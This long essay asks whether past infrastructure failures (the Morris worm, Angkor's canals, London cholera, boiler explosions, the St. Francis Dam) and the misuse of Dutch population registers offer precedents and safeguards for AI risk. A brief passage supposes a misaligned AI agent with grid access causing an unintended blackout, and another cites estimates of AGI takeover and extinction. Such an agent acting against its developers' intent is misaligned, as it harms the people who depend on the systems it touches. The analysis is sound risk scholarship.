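# Infrastructure failure and political oppression as precedents for AI risk

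## What the question asks and how a precedent can answer it

Infrastructure failure and political oppression are two kinds of harm much older than artificial intelligence (AI). Infrastructure means a shared system, such as water, power or transport, that many people depend on and few can replace for themselves. When it fails, they all lose it together. Political oppression here means a state's use of its ordinary instruments, such as population registers and public works, against a minority. People who study the dangers of AI can learn from past harms of both kinds what could go wrong and which safeguards (rules, institutions, devices or practices meant to prevent or limit harm) might work again.

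In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that he meant only to count the machines on the internet. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recounts that the program copied itself from one machine to the next, that Morris could not stop it, and that within a day it had compromised 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines. Nobody, including Morris, wanted this to happen. The harm was deliberate in the Netherlands, where municipalities kept registers that listed each resident's religion, and the German occupiers used them after the invasion of 1940 to find Jews for deportation. A remedy that prevents accidents may do nothing to stop people who intend harm.

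AI could cause either harm. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a browser or a command line. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. A misaligned agent with access to a power grid could cause a blackout that no one intended. An agent that did exactly what a persecuting government intended would count as aligned with its user but would be no less dangerous to the minority. People disagree about whether the old safeguards would still work. On the continuity view, adapted versions of them can protect against most AI hazards, while on the novelty view, at least one hazard makes past experience a poor guide.

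### Four meanings of "new"

People who call a risk new may mean any of four things. It may have a new cause, as when a program takes a harmful step without a person deciding on it. It may have a new scale or speed. It may affect people whom the older harm spared. Or the old remedies may not work against it, whatever its cause or scale. Readers can easily mistake an argument for one of these claims for an argument for another.

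Philosophers met the same confusion when they asked whether computers had created a new ethics. *Foundational issues in information ethics* reports that those who thought so disagreed about in what sense it was unique. *Is Computer Ethics Unique?* offers a practical test, under which an issue is new if no comparison from outside computing settles it and people have to work out new principles and policies. This is the fourth meaning, and it matters most to anyone choosing a safeguard.

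Johnson, in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, took a middle position and called the problems "new species of traditional moral issues". Property disputes are ancient, but software was an unusual thing to own because anyone could copy it without depriving the holder of the original. Lawyers could use patent, copyright or trade secrecy law, but to know which applied, they first had to decide whether a program was an expression of an idea, a process inside a machine or a series of mental steps. On Johnson's account, this question had no correct answer beforehand. Lawyers partly settled what software was by choosing copyright, and later patents for some programs. Extending an old rule to a new thing therefore involves a decision, even when it looks routine.

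Morris's program was new in cause, since it spread without further orders from anyone, and new in speed. The remedy was to prosecute Morris, who became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and was sentenced to probation, fines and community service. The weaknesses he had exposed remained as the internet became commercial, and Bommasani and colleagues judge that the chance to secure its foundations had by then passed.

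In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically cut its potential. He thought humanity had probably faced no significant risk of this sort before the mid-twentieth century, apart from rare comet or asteroid strikes. He also distinguished how many people a harm affects from how badly it affects each of them. On his scheme, humankind could recover from a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade, though the same regime could destroy a people it persecuted. Some peoples have therefore already suffered harm without recovery, but such a harm to all of humanity would be new.

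### When a precedent counts as evidence

An argument from precedent uses what people know about one case, the source, to draw a conclusion about another, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an absurd example of how this goes wrong. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same formal rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but nobody should conclude that congruent line segments do, because the shared rules have no bearing on whether things gather. The philosopher Mary Hesse therefore required that the shared features be causally tied, in the source case, to the feature that one hopes to find in the target.

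British courts have applied something close to this rule. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer owed a duty because carelessness could foreseeably hurt the consumer, who had no chance to inspect the product first. In 1941 a court extended the duty to an engineering firm whose negligent repair had brought down a lift. But a workman injured by a defective crane could not rely on the duty, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew of the defects. The courts treated the lift like the ginger beer because the mechanism was the same, although a lift looks far more like a crane.

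Hesse's condition is probably too strict as a general rule. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and in 1749 he guessed correctly, without a causal theory, that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. But he proposed testing his idea, and nobody can test a catastrophe by experiment. We do not yet understand AI well enough to use anything better than analogies. Easwaran, in a review of Paul Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning*, points out that people typically use analogies in such fields, and that analogies are much weaker than deductive or statistical arguments.

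The favourite precedent for AI risk is nuclear technology. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares the two by their consequences rather than their physics, since a failure of either could be irreversible and worldwide. That resemblance is a reason for caution, but it does not show that nuclear safeguards would work on AI, because many of them depend on the physics of fission. Fission needs rare materials and complex plants, which a state can guard and inspectors can look for. A trained AI model can spread quickly and easily once someone releases its weights (the numbers set during training), and Makrehchi treats this speed as the key difference.

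*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record. Some of them discuss specific mechanisms. One proposal would control advanced computer chips as states control fissile material, because chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. Its proponents concede that chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel. The comparison therefore holds for the supply of hardware but not for the copying of a trained model.

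Hatz's main defence of the analogy is that it can be useful even if AI does not closely resemble nuclear technology. It gives strategists a vocabulary, helps them avoid schemes that have failed before, and makes radical proposals respectable enough to discuss. The second use is the most persuasive. After the Second World War, the Baruch Plan would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, on one reading because it seemed to cement American dominance. That lesson can apply to AI because it concerns a rival's suspicion and has little to do with uranium. However, Hatz excluded works that made no recommendation for AI governance or for reducing AI risk, so the 43 works in the review would not include any by a scholar who studied the nuclear record and found nothing to recommend. They are therefore better evidence of how people use the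 analogy than of how often it misleads them.

### Few cases, chosen classes and the view from survival

Nobody can rerun the Cold War with a different treaty to see what would have changed. Several of the scholars in Hatz's review admit that a lesson about controlling nuclear weapons may rest on a single case and a biased record.

A further difficulty is that writers may choose a precedent partly to suit their audience. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, gives four reasons for relying mainly on nuclear arms control: the stakes are comparable, rival superpowers left a long record of verifiable agreements, people in AI already share intuitions about deterrence, and more analogies would fragment the argument. The last two reasons concern the audience rather than the evidence, and a writer who follows them may leave out the very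 cases that would have supported a different conclusion.

Forecasters face this choice when they pick a reference class, the set of past cases they use to estimate a numerical risk for a new case. Freitas-Groff assembled several such classes in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023) for the risk that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people across nearly all cognitive tasks, would drive humanity extinct. The figures below are weighted averages over fifty years, except for the row on products, which gives a plain share.

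| What Freitas-Groff counted | Average |
|---|---|
| Species that die out because a more capable species arises | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions that cause human extinction | 3.9% |
| Products with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| Current AI systems that kill 8 billion people | 0.07% |
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.005% |

The value in the top row is more than a thousand times the value in the bottom row. Depending on how the classes were combined, the starting estimate for the probability of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

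Even a single row involves choices about what to count. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans arrived. This one fact gives different rates depending on which species count as newcomers. If only humans count, the rate is 50 percent. If all eight species of great ape count, and the other seven caused no extinctions, it is 6.25 percent. Averaged over some 450 primate species, it is about 0.1 percent.

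The row on inventions contains no human extinctions, so its estimate is above zero only because of a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which in effect adds half an extinction and half a non-extinction to the tally. If *n* threatening inventions have come along without killing everyone, the estimated chance that the next one will is 0.5/(*n* + 1). Ten inventions give about 4.5 percent and a hundred give about 0.5 percent. The estimate therefore depends on which inventions are counted as having once looked threatening, and Freitas-Groff accepts that this choice is subjective.

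Critics call this "reference-class tennis" because each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. The second point is stronger. The weights behind the averages came partly from intuition, so readers can't conclude much from the numbers, but they can see that the fear of extinction is based mostly on what humans did to other animals.

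A tally of zero human extinctions is also biased, because no one would be left to record one. Ordinary history has milder versions of this bias. Makrehchi lists seven great upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and concludes that institutions eventually absorbed such shocks. The list includes the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492. But Bostrom cites several Indian nations as examples of peoples annihilated by genocide. Only societies that survived can report that they adapted, so their reports don't show how often societies fail to.

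### Five conditions behind past safeguards

If rates and outcomes transfer so badly, we should instead carry over an account of why a given safeguard worked. The list that follows is a working test that doesn't come from any single author. Each item is a condition that a past case may have met fully, partly or not at all.

- *Traceability.* People could see the harm and trace it to its source. Studies in the 1950s tied smoking to lung cancer while tobacco companies, whose own research agreed, paid for public doubt, and the first American warning label came only in 1966. With AI the difficulty may lie deeper than concealment: *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes AI systems as shaping outcomes that no one can fully attribute to any single human actor.
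- *Room to learn.* Failures came small enough, or slowly enough, for people to correct the next design. Nuclear power and aviation built their reporting systems on this, and those systems also take in near misses, events that could have caused serious harm and did not. Bostrom's objection is that an existential disaster allows no second attempt.
- *Liability.* A court or regulator could make whoever was able to prevent the harm pay for it. Nuclear law often channels liability to the plant's operator and requires insurance. The sentence in the Morris case fell on the man who released the program and cost the designers of insecure systems nothing.
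- *Refusal.* The people whose work the harm required could decline to do it. A deportation takes clerks, police and train crews. Legal protection for whistleblowers, which Bommasani and colleagues recommend for AI companies, is a near relative, though a whistleblower discloses a harm and does not necessarily stop it. The fewer people a task needs, the less this condition is worth.
- *Appeal.* Victims could turn to a body independent of the operator. The consumer with the ginger beer had the courts. A minority has no such body when its persecutor also controls the judges.

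The conditions matter to different degrees for the two harms. A waterworks operator normally wants the water to run, so evidence of a fault, time to fix it and the threat of damages all make a repair more likely. A persecuting state may regard a well-documented harm as a success, in which case only refusal or an outside court offers much resistance. When a condition is missing, a safeguard that depended on it needs a substitute, but disaster does not necessarily follow.

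## Water systems, boilers and dams before 1940

### Angkor's canals

By the thirteenth century Angkor, the Khmer capital in what is now Cambodia, was the most extensive city in the world. It covered about 1,000 square kilometres, and its people depended on a network of canals, embankments, moats and reservoirs that controlled floods and irrigated fields. Builders extended the network over some 600 years without an overall plan, reusing older works or cutting across them, until it had thousands of parts that affected one another. In the fifteenth century the king and his government moved south-east, close to present-day Phnom Penh, and Angkor's population fell steeply. The traditional explanation is that a Siamese army sacked the city in 1431. Since the 1970s some archaeologists have suspected that problems with the water system also contributed.

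*The demise of Angkor* (Penny, Zachreson and colleagues, 2018) examines how heavy rain could have wrecked the city's water system. It uses archaeological maps to model the system as a network of 1,013 channels and 617 junctions, then simulates floods running through it. Where a channel forks, water normally divides between the two branches according to their size. A flood pushes more of the extra water into one branch, and if it runs fast enough there, it scours the bed. The enlarged branch then draws a bigger share of the water. In the other branch the water slows, silt settles, and the channel shrinks, so it gets even less water the next time. Channels downstream that relied on the shrunken branch run short too. This is a cascading failure, in which the loss of one part overloads or disables others in turn.

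If the normal speed of the water is 1, a channel erodes when the speed rises above 1/α and silts up when it drops below β, where α and β lie between 0 and 1. With both at 0.9, erosion starts when the water runs about 11 percent faster than normal, and silting starts when it runs 10 percent slower. The size of the flood is *g*, and *g* = 1 means that twice the normal volume enters the network. The damage, *Q*, is the average change in the flow through each channel after the flood has passed. At *Q* = 0 the water divides as it did before, and at *Q* = 1 a single path carries all of it.

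Simulated floods did almost no damage where the channels resisted erosion, and limited damage where the channels eroded but little silt settled. Where both erosion and silting occurred, each made the other worse and the damage spread. Larger floods produced this runaway pattern over a wider range of α and β, so the exact values hardly mattered for a big enough flood. This is a strength of the model because nobody can measure α and β for canals that filled in centuries ago.

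Field evidence from Angkor partly supports the model. Simulated damage was worst at the forks nearest the rivers, and there a real canal, the Siem Reap, eroded its bed to as much as eight metres below the surface and seems to have captured most of a natural river's flow. Tree rings from the region show long droughts with a run of very wet years between them. But the model omits repairs and burst banks, and it assumes that every mapped channel was working, though some may have been out of use. It shows that the network could have failed in this way but does not show that the failure emptied the city. Penny and colleagues suggested only that the breakdown played a role. Penny sounded surer in the University of Sydney's *Climate stress will make cities more vulnerable* (2018), where he called the weakness "a mechanistic explanation for its demise".

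Four months later he published evidence that the order may have been the reverse. For *Geoarchaeological evidence from Angkor, Cambodia, reveals a gradual decline* (2019), Penny, Hall and colleagues drilled into the sediment of the moat around Angkor Thom, the walled citadel. Pollen, charcoal and washed-in soil indicated that people's use of the land nearby declined steadily from about 1316. By the end of the century swamp plants had overgrown the moat, so people had presumably stopped maintaining it. The researchers inferred that the failure of the canals probably did not cause the elite to leave. The canals may instead have failed because the people who organised repairs had already gone.

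The dates do not show whether the water network failed before or after the decline began. The best estimates for the cutting of the Siem Reap canal are 1345 and 1356, a generation after the decline began, but the wider radiocarbon range runs from 1268 to 1423. The sediment came from a single site near the south gate. Archaeologists broadly accept that the water network broke down and that the climate contributed. They agree much less on whether this is why people left. Other proposed explanations include war, trade, religion and disease, and Penny and colleagues judged that none of the explanations had proved decisive. Maintenance matters in either case. If the repair crews left first, floods may have destroyed a network that would have survived in better repair.

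### Bad air and London's cholera

In Victorian London, most doctors and officials believed that cholera came from miasma, or bad air given off by sewage and rotting matter. This was reasonable, since the poorest districts stank and many people died there. William Farr, the statistician at the General Register Office, found that cholera deaths in the 1849 epidemic fell steadily with height above the Thames. This seemed to confirm the theory, since foul air would collect on low ground, but people there also tended to drink dirtier water. *Simulating long-term impacts of mortality shocks* (2021) calls this pattern, known as Farr's law of elevation, a textbook case of an unexpected correlation that gained great influence.

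The belief did harm when officials acted on it. In the late 1840s, London's sewer authorities flushed filth from drains and cesspools into the Thames to get rid of the smell, while several companies were pumping drinking water from it.

John Snow, a London physician, argued in 1849 that cholera was an infection of the gut. He thought that something in a patient's waste multiplied inside the next person who swallowed it, whether from unwashed hands, food or water. Few doctors accepted this. Parliament nevertheless passed an Act in 1852 that gave London's water companies until 1855 to stop drawing from the tidal Thames. When cholera returned in 1853, the Lambeth company had already moved its intake upstream to Thames Ditton, beyond the reach of London's sewage, but the Southwark and Vauxhall company was still drawing from the river at Battersea.

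The two companies had once competed for the same customers, which made the comparison unusually fair. Snow explained in *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London* that both companies' pipes ran down the same streets and into nearly all the same courts and alleys. A house often had a different supplier from its neighbours on either side, and both companies served rich and poor. This divided some 300,000 people into two groups that, as far as he could see, differed only in their water. Miasma could not explain a large difference in cholera between the groups, because next-door neighbours breathe the same air.

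Snow tried to identify the water supplier of every house in which someone had died. He looked for evidence beyond the tenant's word, such as a receipt for the water rate. He could also tell the two suppliers' water apart by testing it for salt. Sea water had moved up the Thames during the dry summer, so Southwark and Vauxhall water held nearly forty grains of salt per gallon, while Lambeth water held less than one.

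In the first seven weeks of the 1854 epidemic, Snow and an assistant traced 1,263 deaths to the 40,046 houses that Southwark and Vauxhall supplied, or 315 deaths per 10,000 houses. Lambeth supplied 26,107 houses, where 98 people died, or 38 per 10,000. The risk was more than eight times as high on the dirty supply. In the rest of London the rate was about 55, calculated from Snow's counts, although his table lists 59. After the seventh week, Farr had the district registrars continue the inquiry. The rates below are the deaths in each period divided by the same numbers of houses.

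| Period in 1854 | Southwark and Vauxhall deaths | Per 10,000 houses | Lambeth deaths | Per 10,000 houses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 9 to August 5 | 286 | 71 | 14 | 5 | 13.3 |
| August 6 to August 26 | 977 | 244 | 84 | 32 | 7.6 |
| August 27 to November 4 | 2,443 | 610 | 313 | 120 | 5.1 |

The ratio shrank as the epidemic went on. Snow argued that this happened because nearly all the early victims had caught cholera from river water, while later ones also caught it from other people, and because Lambeth customers ate some meals away from home. This explanation fits his theory, although someone who believed that bad air caused cholera could have read the same decline as a sign that water mattered less than Snow thought.

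His figures had other weaknesses. The Southwark and Vauxhall totals include whole districts that Lambeth's pipes did not reach, so the comparison is not purely between neighbours. The supplier was unknown for 601 deaths in the last ten weeks. Snow also gave rates per person, but the population estimates he used imply exactly the same average for both companies, 6.66 people per house. Someone had evidently multiplied the number of houses by that average, so the rates per person are not an independent check.

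In 1856 Snow obtained house counts for each subdistrict. These were flawed too, since they left out streets without a death, which contained about a ninth of the houses. But in every subdistrict that both Southwark and Vauxhall and Lambeth supplied, people on Southwark and Vauxhall water had died at much higher rates. A separate official count found 130 deaths per 10,000 people on Southwark and Vauxhall water and 37 on Lambeth's. Errors of this kind seem unlikely to have produced the whole difference.

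Even so, the evidence did not quickly persuade the people in charge. In 1866 the East London company let sewage-contaminated water back into its supply, and 908 people died in a single week. According to *Simulating long-term impacts of mortality shocks*, the Medical Officer tried to exonerate the company. By then London was building a large sewer system, which Parliament had hurried along to get rid of the river's stench after it became unbearable in the summer of 1858. The sewers also carried much of the filth away from the drinking water.

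People could therefore adopt a good safeguard for a bad reason, or before they agreed on the cause of the harm, as Parliament had in 1852. Snow's proof depended on the two companies happening to move their intakes at different times, which gave him a dirty supply to compare with the clean one.

### How many lives clean water saved

Snow's comparison showed that dirty water killed people, but not how much of the later fall in urban deaths came from cleaning it. David Cutler and Grant Miller tried to measure this in a 2005 article, *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances*. They studied 13 large American cities between 1900 and 1936. The cities began to filter and chlorinate their water in different years, so Cutler and Miller could look for an extra fall in deaths after each city started. They concluded that clean water accounted for 43 percent of the fall in total mortality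 and 74 percent of the fall in infant mortality.

Both figures were too high because of an arithmetic error. In *Erratum*, Cutler and Miller explained that they had divided a change in logarithms by a change in percent. Their estimated effect on the natural logarithm of total mortality was −0.13, which means about 12 percent fewer deaths, since *e*^−0.13 is 0.878. Total mortality had fallen by 30 percent, so the corrected share of that decline is 12.2 divided by 30, or 41 percent. The same correction cut the infant share to 59 percent.

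The breakdown by disease is harder to accept. Waterborne diseases accounted for only about 5 percentage points of the 41. Pneumonia, tuberculosis, meningitis and diphtheria accounted for another 20, and people do not normally catch these from water. Bad water may have weakened people so that other infections killed them. Alternatively, cities may have improved their milk, food or housing at about the same time as their water, in which case the estimate wrongly attributes all of the benefit to water. Reassuringly, Cutler and Miller found that clean water had no effect on cancer or diabetes, but better food or milk would also have reduced infections without affecting cancer.

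Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, repeated the analysis for 25 cities up to 1940 and included sewage treatment and rules on clean milk. Filtration was associated with an 11 to 12 percent reduction in infant mortality, and none of the other measures appeared to contribute. Infant mortality in the original 13 cities had fallen by 62 percent, so an effect of this size would explain less than a fifth of that decline.

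They also went back to the original data and reported in a Cato Institute brief that 79 of the 410 infant death counts contained transcription errors. Correcting these and other mistakes, they reported, cut the estimated effect of filtration on infant mortality by two-thirds. The NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition* reports that using consistent census population figures halved the estimated effect on total mortality.

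In a reply also titled *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, Cutler and Miller (2022) accepted the clear data errors and a smaller effect on infants, but still credited filtration with 38 percent of the fall in total mortality. They attributed much of the remaining gap to how each side treated years when a city had filters for only part of the year, and to population figures for which no ideal source exists. Anderson, Charles and Rees answered that the result for total mortality was "extremely fragile".

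An estimate that changes this much with the population figures is not very reliable. The safest conclusion is that filtration sharply reduced typhoid and saved a substantial number of infants. Its share of the overall decline could be 38 percent or far less. Economists with death records for dozens of cities still disagree about how much good clean water did, even though almost everyone today would call it one of the most successful safeguards in history.

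### Shared pipes in segregated cities

Many of the same American cities that denied Black residents equal schools, jobs and votes largely did not deny them clean water. *Water, Race, and Disease* (2004), by the economic historian Werner Troesken, argues that prejudice was as strong in waterworks as elsewhere, but that acting on it was expensive and seemed dangerous to white residents. Around 1900, Troesken observes, Black and white families in cities lived "almost side by side". A water main that served white houses also passed Black ones, so leaving those out took extra trouble and saved little. White residents also feared catching typhoid and other diseases from Black neighbours who lacked clean water or sewers.

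According to the NBER summary, Anderson, Charles, Rees and Tianyi Wang compared Black and white infant deaths between 1906 and 1938. Chlorinating the water, which was cheap, was associated with a 9 percent fall in Black infant mortality and no visible change among white infants. Among Black children under two, deaths from diarrhoea and enteritis fell by 17 percent. Filtration plants reduced Black and white deaths about equally.

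These results show that Black families were on the shared supply and benefited from improvements to it. If cities had kept them off the mains, treating the water could hardly have helped their children more than anyone else's. Black parents may have had less means to boil or disinfect water at home, and their children were more often poorly nourished, so a cleaner supply would have mattered more to them. The researchers regard this as consistent with Troesken's argument. It is, but it tests only half of the argument, because infant deaths are evidence of who drank the water, not of why city councils laid the pipes. Councils might have served Black streets to collect more in water rates.

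A better test of the motive would compare cities where Black and white families lived close together with cities where they lived apart. Troesken's argument implies that service should have been less equal where they lived apart, because the city could end the water main at the edge of the white district and white residents would have had less reason to fear infection. Black residents' protection would then have depended on where they lived rather than on a right that a court would enforce. This protection also covers only harms that spread to everyone through the shared system. When a whole city is mostly Black and its suburbs use another water source, as in Flint a century later, a bad supply can poison the city's residents without affecting the suburbs.

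### Steam boilers from 1816 to 1915

A boiler explodes when the steam pressure exceeds what its shell can hold, because the pressure has risen too far or because rust, poor iron or a crack has weakened the metal. Early steamboat engineers disagreed about the cause, and some thought that water touching red-hot iron gave off explosive hydrogen. After a series of fatal explosions, the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate in the 1830s. The institute's experiments refuted the hydrogen theory and showed that an ordinary, gradual rise in pressure could burst a boiler violently. John Burke's 1966 article *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* describes the Treasury's payment as the first federal grant for research into a technology.

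In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati, killing about 150 people, and Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that July. The law required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months, but it set no pressure limit and specified no test for inspectors to apply. It also required owners to employ skilled engineers without defining skill. Owners paid the inspectors' fees, so an inspector who failed too many boilers could expect to lose business.

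The Act was stricter on liability. In a suit for damages, an explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could prove otherwise. Explosions continued, and Burke reports about 70 between 1841 and 1848, with some 625 deaths, and an official estimate of 2,562 deaths since 1816. An owner or captain who raised the pressure to win a race benefited immediately and would face a lawsuit only later, if at all.

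Several more disasters brought the matter back to Congress in 1852. Opponents appealed to property rights, and Senator Robert Stockton of New Jersey asked how a man's property could still be his own if a federal officer controlled it. Congress passed a much stronger Act that August. Inspectors now had to test each boiler with water at well above its working pressure, so that a weak shell would fail without a steam explosion. The Act capped working pressure, required makers to stamp their boiler plates, and made engineers and pilots obtain licences that inspectors could revoke. The president appointed nine supervising inspectors to oversee the local ones. The Act covered passenger steamers but not freight boats, ferries or tugs.

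Deaths then fell steeply. The historian Louis Hunter counted more than 1,000 deaths from explosions on the western rivers between 1848 and 1852, and a little over 200 between 1854 and 1858. Part of that fall would probably have happened without the Act. Congress acted because the preceding years had been exceptionally bad, and such years tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Compared with the calmer 1840s, deaths fell from roughly 80 a year to roughly 45, and the earlier figure covers more waters. Railways were also taking passengers off the rivers, and builders were getting better iron and gauges. The Act probably saved many lives, since its tests and licences dealt with known causes of explosions, but the raw before-and-after figures exaggerate its effect.

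Annual inspections did not prevent the worst steamboat disaster. In April 1865 the *Sultana* left Vicksburg with about 2,000 people aboard, though its legal capacity was 376. Most were Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. The captain earned money for every soldier he carried, and he had accepted a quick patch on a leaking boiler because a proper repair would have made him miss the trip. The boilers exploded near Memphis, killing well over 1,000 people. An annual inspection could not stop a captain from overloading his boat and cutting short a repair between inspections.

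On land, factory boilers had no federal inspectors. Insurers partly filled the gap. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Hartford, Connecticut, in 1866, insured boilers and regularly sent its own inspectors to examine them. It lost money whenever an insured boiler burst, so it had a financial reason to insist on repairs, unlike the inspectors of 1838, who earned the same fee whether or not a boiler later exploded. But factories bought this insurance by choice, and an owner whose boiler was too dangerous to insure could keep running it.

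On March 20, 1905, an old boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. It shot up through the building, the floors collapsed, and fire spread through the wreckage. Fifty-eight people died. Engineers blamed a hidden crack in a lap seam, the joint where one edge of a boiler plate overlapped the other. A shell with an overlap is not perfectly round, so the metal there bends a little every time the pressure rises, and a crack can grow beneath the overlap where no inspector can see it. The better remedy was to change the design by setting the edges end to end and riveting straps across the joint, since more frequent inspection would not have helped much.

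Massachusetts created a Board of Boiler Rules in 1907 to write requirements in this kind of detail, and Ohio followed in 1911. Manufacturers then found that a boiler they could sell in one state might be illegal in the next. Many of them came to want a single standard, and in 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee to write one. It published its first boiler code in 1915. The central rule for the shell was a formula:

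maximum working pressure = (*S* × *t* × *E*) / (*R* × *F*)

Here *S* is the strength of the steel, *t* the thickness of the plate, *E* the share of the plate's strength that the riveted seam keeps, *R* the radius of the boiler, and *F* a safety factor, normally 5. For half-inch steel with a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch, a seam that keeps 80 percent of the plate's strength, and a radius of 30 inches, the pressure limit is 55,000 × 0.5 × 0.8 / (30 × 5), or about 147 pounds per square inch. In theory the shell would burst at five times that pressure. The margin allows for bad steel, wear, mistakes, and causes of weakness that the committee had not thought of.

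The ASME could not compel anyone to follow its code. States and cities made it binding by adopting it, and their inspectors could then refuse to certify a boiler that did not comply. In the early 1900s several hundred boilers exploded in the United States each year, killing hundreds of people. Over the following decades explosions became rare, although engineers were running boilers at much higher pressures. The code deserves part of the credit, along with better steel, boilers that held their water in many small tubes, and electric motors that let factories do without boilers of their own. From 1911, state workers' compensation laws also made employers pay for injuries more reliably than lawsuits had. The states adopted the code in different years, so a researcher could in principle separate its effect from the others, as Cutler and Miller tried to do for water.

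Boilers were well suited to regulation. They failed often and one at a time, they left wreckage that engineers could study, and the same formula applied to every cylindrical shell. Even so, the ASME code came ninety-nine years after the first deadly steamboat explosions of 1816.

### Electric wires and the St. Francis Dam

Rules for electricity came more quickly. In the 1880s competing companies strung telegraph, telephone and lighting wires on poles above the streets of New York. The authorities ordered the wires moved underground, but the companies obtained court injunctions to keep them up. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks touched a live wire above a Manhattan street and died in front of a crowd. Public anger overcame the companies' resistance, and the city began cutting the wires down. Much of New York went without electric light that winter and used gas lamps and candles instead.

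Businesses also used the deaths against their rivals, though without lasting success. Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, called for a ban on his competitors' alternating current. Burying the wires would have made both kinds of current safer, but Edison opposed it, arguing that it would only move the deaths into manholes, houses and offices. Gas companies encouraged the public's fear of electricity, though gas lighting caused more fires and deaths.

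Fire insurers did more lasting good. In 1881, well before Feeks died, New York's fire underwriters issued rules for wiring, and they charged less to insure buildings that followed them. Insurers and engineers drew up a national electrical code in 1897, and a year later the testing body that became Underwriters Laboratories published a list of approved devices. The lower premium gave even owners who cared nothing for safety a reason to comply. The discount worked because fires were common enough for insurers to know how much bad wiring cost them.

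Large dams fail much less often, but a single failure can kill hundreds of people. William Mulholland, the chief engineer of Los Angeles's water department, built the St. Francis Dam north of the city in the 1920s. During planning and construction he raised its height by twenty feet without widening the base to match. California already had a dam safety law, but it exempted cities that had their own engineers, so nobody outside his department had to approve the design. On March 12, 1928, the dam keeper reported a muddy leak. Mulholland inspected it and judged the dam safe. The dam collapsed about twelve hours later, killing more than 400 people.

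The coroner's jury concluded that no one man, however eminent, should have sole judgement over a dam of that size. In 1929 California ended the exemption for cities and gave the state engineer authority over the design, construction and upkeep of dams. An outside reviewer would probably have objected to the extra height. It is less certain that he would have rejected the site, because one side of the dam rested on an ancient landslide that few geologists of the time would have recognised.

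## Population registers and identity papers as tools of persecution

A population register is an official list of residents, often with address, religion or ancestry, that a state keeps up to date. States use registers to collect taxes, organise elections and plan schools. Some have also used them to find members of a minority in order to deport, confine or kill them. Unlike the harm from a failed dam or boiler, this harm can occur while the register works exactly as its designers intended.

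*The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) lists ten cases in which officials used population records to commit major human rights abuses, or tried to build systems that invited such use. Six are from the Holocaust. The others are the expulsion of Native Americans from their lands, the US incarceration of Japanese Americans, forced migration under Stalin and the Rwandan genocide of 1994.

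### From an entry to an arrest

It takes four steps to turn a register into a means of finding people. Officials first record a category, such as religion or race. They then attach it to a name and a current address, which the police need to make an arrest just as a tax office needs them to send a bill. Next, the state issues a card or tag that people must carry, so that the record goes with them when they leave home. Finally, the police receive the list, or the power to demand the card.

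After a census in 1884, officials on the San Carlos reservation, in what is now Arizona, gave each man a brass tag. Its shape stood for his tribe, a letter on it for his band, and a number identified him. Officials severely punished anyone who failed to wear the tag. An officer looking for deer poachers later walked along a line of men without a word, read their tags and picked out the ones he wanted.

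Police can sometimes target members of a minority without knowing their names. Seltzer and Anderson distinguish macrodata, which are totals for a country or a large city, from microdata, which are the records of individuals. Between the two they place mesodata, which are totals for areas so small that someone could use them to plan a raid. For example, police could use a table showing that forty members of a minority live in one village to decide where to go. Confidentiality laws usually protect only microdata.

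### The occupied Netherlands

The Dutch completed their register before the war. In 1938 H. W. Methorst, who directed the Central Bureau of Statistics, described a system that would follow each person "from cradle to grave" and simplify both municipal administration and social research. J. L. Lentz, who succeeded him as head of population registration, designed a identity card that was very hard to forge and carried a photograph and a fingerprint. Germany invaded in May 1940, and by early 1941 Lentz had adapted the system to register Jews and Roma separately. Seltzer and Anderson judged that officials like Lentz acted more from professional zeal and career ambition than from ideology or fear, though they warned that the cases studied so far might not be typical.

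*The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) describes how the German occupiers registered Jews. In January 1941 the German governor, Arthur Seyss-Inquart, ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register by late February. Hardly anyone seems to have refused, and 160,820 people registered. The Germans counted 140,001 of them as Jews, mostly because they had three or more Jewish grandparents. Municipal clerks copied the information onto each person's card in the ordinary register and sent the forms to Lentz's inspectorate in The Hague. The inspectorate used the forms to make two copies of a card index of Jews, with the help of twenty-five typists from the Jewish Council, the body through which the Germans passed orders to Jews. One copy went to the German office that chose whom to send to the transit camp at Westerbork, from which trains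 began to leave for the death camps in July 1942.

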